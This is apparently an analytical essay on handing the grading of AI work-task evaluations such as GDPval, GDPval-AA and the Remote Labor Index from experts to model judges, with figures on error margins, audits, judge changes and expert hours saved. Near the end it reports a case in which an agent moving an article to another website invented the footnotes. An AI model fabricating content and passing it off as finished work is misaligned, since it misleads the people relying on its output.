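Different parts of an evaluation can be at different stages. When grading a financial model, the evaluator might only audit the code that checks the totals, while experts still grade every layout.

### Parallel grading

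During parallel grading, the official score comes from people. Running the machine as well takes almost no extra expert time, because the experts would have graded the work anyway. Before starting, the evaluator should fix the grader's prompt and write down which results would justify moving on. Reasonable conditions are:

- For every system, the machine's score is within 5 points of the experts' score, even after allowing for the margin of error.
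- The grader agrees with experts about as often as they agree with one another, after correcting for chance.
- At least one of the systems came out after the evaluator had fixed the prompt.

Applying the condition about a newer system would have shown that the Remote Labor Index's automated judge was far too lenient with systems released after the judge was tuned.

The 5-point limit is stricter than it looks because the observed difference between the grader's and the expert's scores has to stay below it even after the margin of error is added. A full GDPval round has 660 deliverables per system. If the grader and an expert disagree on 10 per cent of them, the margin is about 2.4 points, so the observed difference has to be below 2.6. GDPval's own grader disagrees with experts about 34 per cent of the time, which raises the margin to about 4.4 points. The observed difference would then have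 to be below 0.6, and even an unbiased grader would usually exceed that by chance.

### Sampling

Once the automated grader meets these conditions, it can grade all the work, and experts regrade a random sample of each system's work. The evaluator uses the experts' grades to correct the automated score and publishes the corrected score.

Experts also regrade disputed cases to find out why the grader makes mistakes. Disputed cases include deliverables on which a panel's judges disagree and verdicts that change with the order of presentation. The experts' grades on these cases need weights if they count towards the score.

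The evaluator can move on to auditing when the corrections have stayed small for several new systems in a row and the disputed cases no longer reveal new kinds of error. One system isn't enough because, with 198 regraded comparisons and 10 per cent disagreement, the estimate of the grader's bias has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Pooling five systems reduces the margin to about 2 points, but the average can hide a large bias towards one of them, so the evaluator should also check each system separately.

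### Auditing

Between audits, the published score comes from the automated grader, perhaps with a correction from the last audit. This saves the most labour, but it assumes that the grader's bias stays the same from one audit to the next.

An audit has to be large enough to detect a change in the grader's errors. Suppose the grader used to disagree with experts on 10 per cent of comparisons, with its errors cancelling out, and has since become too lenient. An audit of 200 comparisons would detect a 12-point shift roughly 96 per cent of the time, but a 5-point shift less than half the time. The Remote Labor Index judge's error on GPT-5.5 was about 12 points. An evaluator ranking systems 5 points apart therefore needs larger audits or should keep sampling.

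The evaluator should audit the grader on a fixed schedule, for example twice a year, and also whenever there are signs of trouble. If the evaluator audits only when scores look odd, a grader whose errors produce plausible scores can go unchecked for years.

### When to move back

Some events should return an evaluation to an earlier stage, at least for the systems or tasks they affect:

- **A system scores well above any in the validation sample.** Nobody has tested the grader on work that good, so people should grade that system in full.
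- **The provider retires the judge model.** The replacement is a new grader, even if its name is nearly the same.
- **The tasks, file types or harness change.** A grader tested on memos may misread slide decks.
- **A panel's judges disagree more often than before.** This costs nothing to monitor and can appear before anyone has regraded the work, though it misses shared errors.
- **Scores approach the ceiling.** The remaining failures are then few enough for the grader's mistakes to outnumber them.

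When a system succeeds on nearly every task, many of the deliverables an automated grader fails are good. Suppose the system succeeds on 95 per cent of tasks and the grader is right 95 per cent of the time on both good and bad work. The grader fails 9.5 per cent of the deliverables, and half of those are good. At that point, experts should review every deliverable the grader fails and a sample of those it passes.

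The ceiling can also be lower than 100 per cent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.5 won or tied 84.9 per cent of its GDPval comparisons, compared with 83.0 per cent for GPT‑5.4, a difference equal to about four of the 220 public tasks. If each expert gives the majority verdict 82 per cent of the time, as in the earlier illustration based on GDPval's agreement rate, a system whose work most experts prefer on every task would win only 82 per cent of individual verdicts. Experts probably agree more when one deliverable is clearly better, so the true ceiling should be higher, but some of GPT‑5.5's remaining losses may be noise.

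Better grading can't distinguish systems that all do the tasks well. Artificial Analysis now counts only 40 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2 in its overall index, because seven leading models solved the other 30 in all five attempts. An evaluation of paid work can drop such tasks too, but the grader then needs retesting on the harder tasks that remain, where its error rate is probably higher.

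### How far organisations have gone

The Center for AI Safety has tried parallel grading on the Remote Labor Index, but the model judge failed, so people still do the official grading. In the first round of Mercor's APEX-Agents, a model judge did all the routine grading, and experts checked it on only a small sample. Relying on the judge this much is easier to defend for APEX-Agents than it would be for design work, because the criteria are specific and the judge's agreement with experts is high.

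OpenAI's practice is less clear. It released GDPval with expert grading as the standard and offered its automated grader as a rough substitute. The announcement of GPT-5.5 gives GDPval scores for six models, but neither its main results table nor its passage on knowledge work names the grader. Epoch AI, which takes its GDPval results from the public leaderboard, describes the scoring as blinded comparison by experts. This suggests that experts still graded the later models, but a general description of the test doesn't establish who graded GPT-5.5.

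Readers need to know which evaluation method was used, because changing it can change how the systems rank. OpenAI reports 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 80.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. On GDPval-AA, which uses model judges, a July 2026 snapshot from systems-analysis.ru shows Opus 4.7 ahead by 79 points, which implies that it would win about 61 per cent of matches between the two. The two evaluations differ in their harnesses and opponents as well as their graders, so the reversal doesn't show which ranking is right.

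By September, GDPval had dropped out of OpenAI's results tables. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* instead lists some internal tests, AutomationBench (which is graded by code), and version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several evaluations into one score. That version included GDPval-AA, so OpenAI's own test contributed to the reported results only through another company's automated version of it.

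### The history of GDPval-AA

Artificial Analysis has used model judges for GDPval-AA from the start, so people never did the official grading. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes the original method, in which Gemini 3 Pro decided whether each match was a win, a loss or a tie. Since then, the company has changed the judges three times and the scale's reference point twice.

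| Change in 2026 | Judges | Reference point | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: enters the index | Gemini 3 Pro, then Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original scale | Included |
| June: version 2 | Panel of three models | Human work at 1000 | 20% |
| September: weight halved | Panel of three models | Human work at 1000 | 10% |
| September: panel updated | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | Human work at 1000 | 10% |
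| September: version 2.1 | Same as above | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 | 10% |
| October: leaves the index | Same as above | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 | None |

The company had to make the first change of judge because Google deprecated Gemini 3 Pro within months of the launch. The June update then changed the judges, the scale, the software in the sandbox and the turn limit (from 100 to 250) all at once. If a system's rank changed, outsiders couldn't tell whether the new judges preferred its work or the extra turns had improved it. In September, the company updated the judges and the scale in separate releases, which makes the effect of each easier to isolate.

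All three knowledge-work tests in the November index now use code or written criteria for at least part of the grade. AA-Briefcase accounts for 15 per cent of the index score, and AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf account for 5 per cent each. GDPval-AA continues as a separate ranking, and Artificial Analysis has used it to rate systems released in November.

The company used human judgement to choose the model that checks short answers on two other tests, but its description of GDPval-AA's grading gives no rate of agreement with experts. Comparing the GDPval-AA panel's verdicts on matches with a few hundred from experts would show whether the panel deserves similar trust.

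### Keeping scores comparable when the grader changes

Claude Opus 4.5 had a GDPval-AA rating of 1399 when the evaluation entered the index in January, and a rating of 1452 on the original scale by July. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis replaced the judge and revised the ratings to deal with rare sandbox failures, and new systems joined the ranking. Someone who compared the January rating with a new system's July rating could mistake this 53-point change for a difference between the systems.

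Fixing one anchor system's rating at 1600 stops the whole scale from drifting, but the other ratings still depend on how the judges compare those systems with the anchor. If the anchor writes short reports and a new judge tends to pick longer ones, most other systems would gain points without having changed. The evaluator can detect this by tracking several reference systems with different styles.

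Freezing ratings keeps published scores stable. For its index, Artificial Analysis takes a system's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the system, and converts it with

contribution = (rating − 500) / 2000,

limited to between 0 and 1. GDPval-AA v2 used the same rule. Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1818 in June and about 1756 in July, according to systems-analysis.ru. With a weight of 20 per cent, that drop would have cost it 0.6 index points if the rating hadn't been frozen. This sounds small, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were only 0.3 points apart on version 4.1.1, according to OpenAI. Freezing prevents such movements but doesn't remove the cause. Two systems added months apart may have frozen ratings from different judges and opponents.

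Keeping the same judge for each criterion avoids the problem as long as that judge is available. In September, Artificial Analysis updated the models that make AA-Briefcase's comparisons but kept its rubric judges, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each criterion therefore has the same judge for a system tested in November as for one tested in August. However, old judges have to grade work from increasingly capable systems, and their providers can withdraw them.

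The most informative method is to have the new judge regrade old deliverables. Suppose system X scored 60 per cent under the old judge and a newer system, Y, scores 68 per cent under the new one. If the new judge gives X's old deliverables 65 per cent, 5 of the 8 points come from the change of judge and 3 from the difference between the systems. Artificial Analysis regraded every model for CritPt v2 in November, after the test's developers made the grading more robust. It also regraded a coding test after discovering that correct but slow programs had failed because of a 60-second limit.

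The evaluator can regrade old work only if it has kept every deliverable, with its brief and input files. Expert verdicts on that work are worth keeping too. If a judge model is withdrawn, the evaluator can test a replacement on them without paying for new grades, as long as nobody has used the same verdicts to write the replacement's prompt. Experts still have to grade some output from the newest systems, because old deliverables can't show how the new judge handles better work.

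If a provider announces that it will withdraw a judge, the evaluator should run the old and new judges on the same deliverables before the shutdown. If the results differ too much to reconcile, it is better to start a new series under a new version number, as Artificial Analysis did with Harvey's legal tasks.

### How many hours the handover saves

GDPval's original design needs 1,980 expert comparisons per system, or about 1,980 hours at an hour each. If an automated grader does the comparisons and experts regrade a tenth of them, the experts do only 198. But an evaluator without an automated grader could also do only 198 comparisons, and the margin of error on a win rate near 50 per cent would then grow from roughly 3 points to 7. The automated grader should therefore be valued only for the precision it adds to those 198 comparisons.

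Some new labour also appears. Suppose the evaluator's costs are:

- 198 hours per system for the random sample
- 50 hours per system for settling disputed verdicts
- 440 hours, once, for writing and testing criteria, at two hours for each of 220 tasks
- 440 hours for validating the judge, with two experts grading one deliverable per task

Evaluating each system therefore takes 248 hours, after 880 hours of initial preparation. Even the first system takes less time than under the original design (1,128 hours instead of 1,980), though its score is less precise.

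A fairer comparison is with people working alone to the same precision. The table assumes a win rate of 50 per cent, no ties, a grader that is equally accurate on wins and losses, and a weighted correction using all 660 deliverables. It leaves out the small extra precision that the disputed cases could provide.

| Grader agrees with experts | Human grades needed for the same precision without the grader | Hours saved per system | Systems needed to recover 880 hours |
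|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 213 | −35 | Never |
| 80% | 265 | 17 | More than 50 |
| 90% | 359 | 111 | 8 |
| 95% | 457 | 209 | 5 |

With an automated grader as accurate as OpenAI's, sampling takes more time than it saves, and the evaluator would do better to have experts grade 213 comparisons without it. At 90 per cent agreement, automation makes up the time invested in it after eight systems if the grader stays the same. Each full validation of a new grader takes another 440 hours, which is as much time as automation saves on four systems. If graders changed as often as they did in GDPval-AA, an organisation that tests only a few systems a year would never make up the time invested unless it could reuse old expert verdicts.

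How often the evaluator runs an audit affects these figures more than how good the grader is. Auditing 200 comparisons once for every five systems averages 40 hours per system, but the evaluator must be willing to publish some systems' scores without an expert having checked them. Most of the 90 or 95 per cent savings that people hope for from automation depend on publishing these unchecked scores.

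Besides saving hours, automation lets developers compare prompts or reasoning settings that nobody would pay experts to grade, since a machine can grade a full round overnight. If the grader's bias is the same for two versions of a system, it cancels out when their scores are compared. A moderately accurate grader can therefore be useful for choosing between versions even when its scores aren't accurate enough to publish. Experts should still check the final choice, because a new prompt can change features the grader overrates, such as length.

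All these estimates assume that checking a machine's work takes less time than doing it, which isn't always true. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member gave agents three tasks from the organisation's own work in February. None of the results was good enough to use:

- An interactive version of an economic model ran, but many of its predictions differed greatly from those of the original.
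- An article about a forecasting survey still had so many small errors after two rounds of feedback, with about 40 comments, that the author would rather have rewritten it from scratch.
- An agent moving a finished article to another website, part of a job that usually takes the author about two hours, invented the footnotes.

When a model drafts criteria or reference answers, experts may spend as long correcting the drafts as they would writing their own, though newer models may produce better drafts. Before counting on any time savings, the evaluator can have experts write criteria for 10 tasks from scratch and correct a model's drafts for another 10, and record the time for each. If correcting takes as long as writing, the experts should keep writing the criteria themselves.
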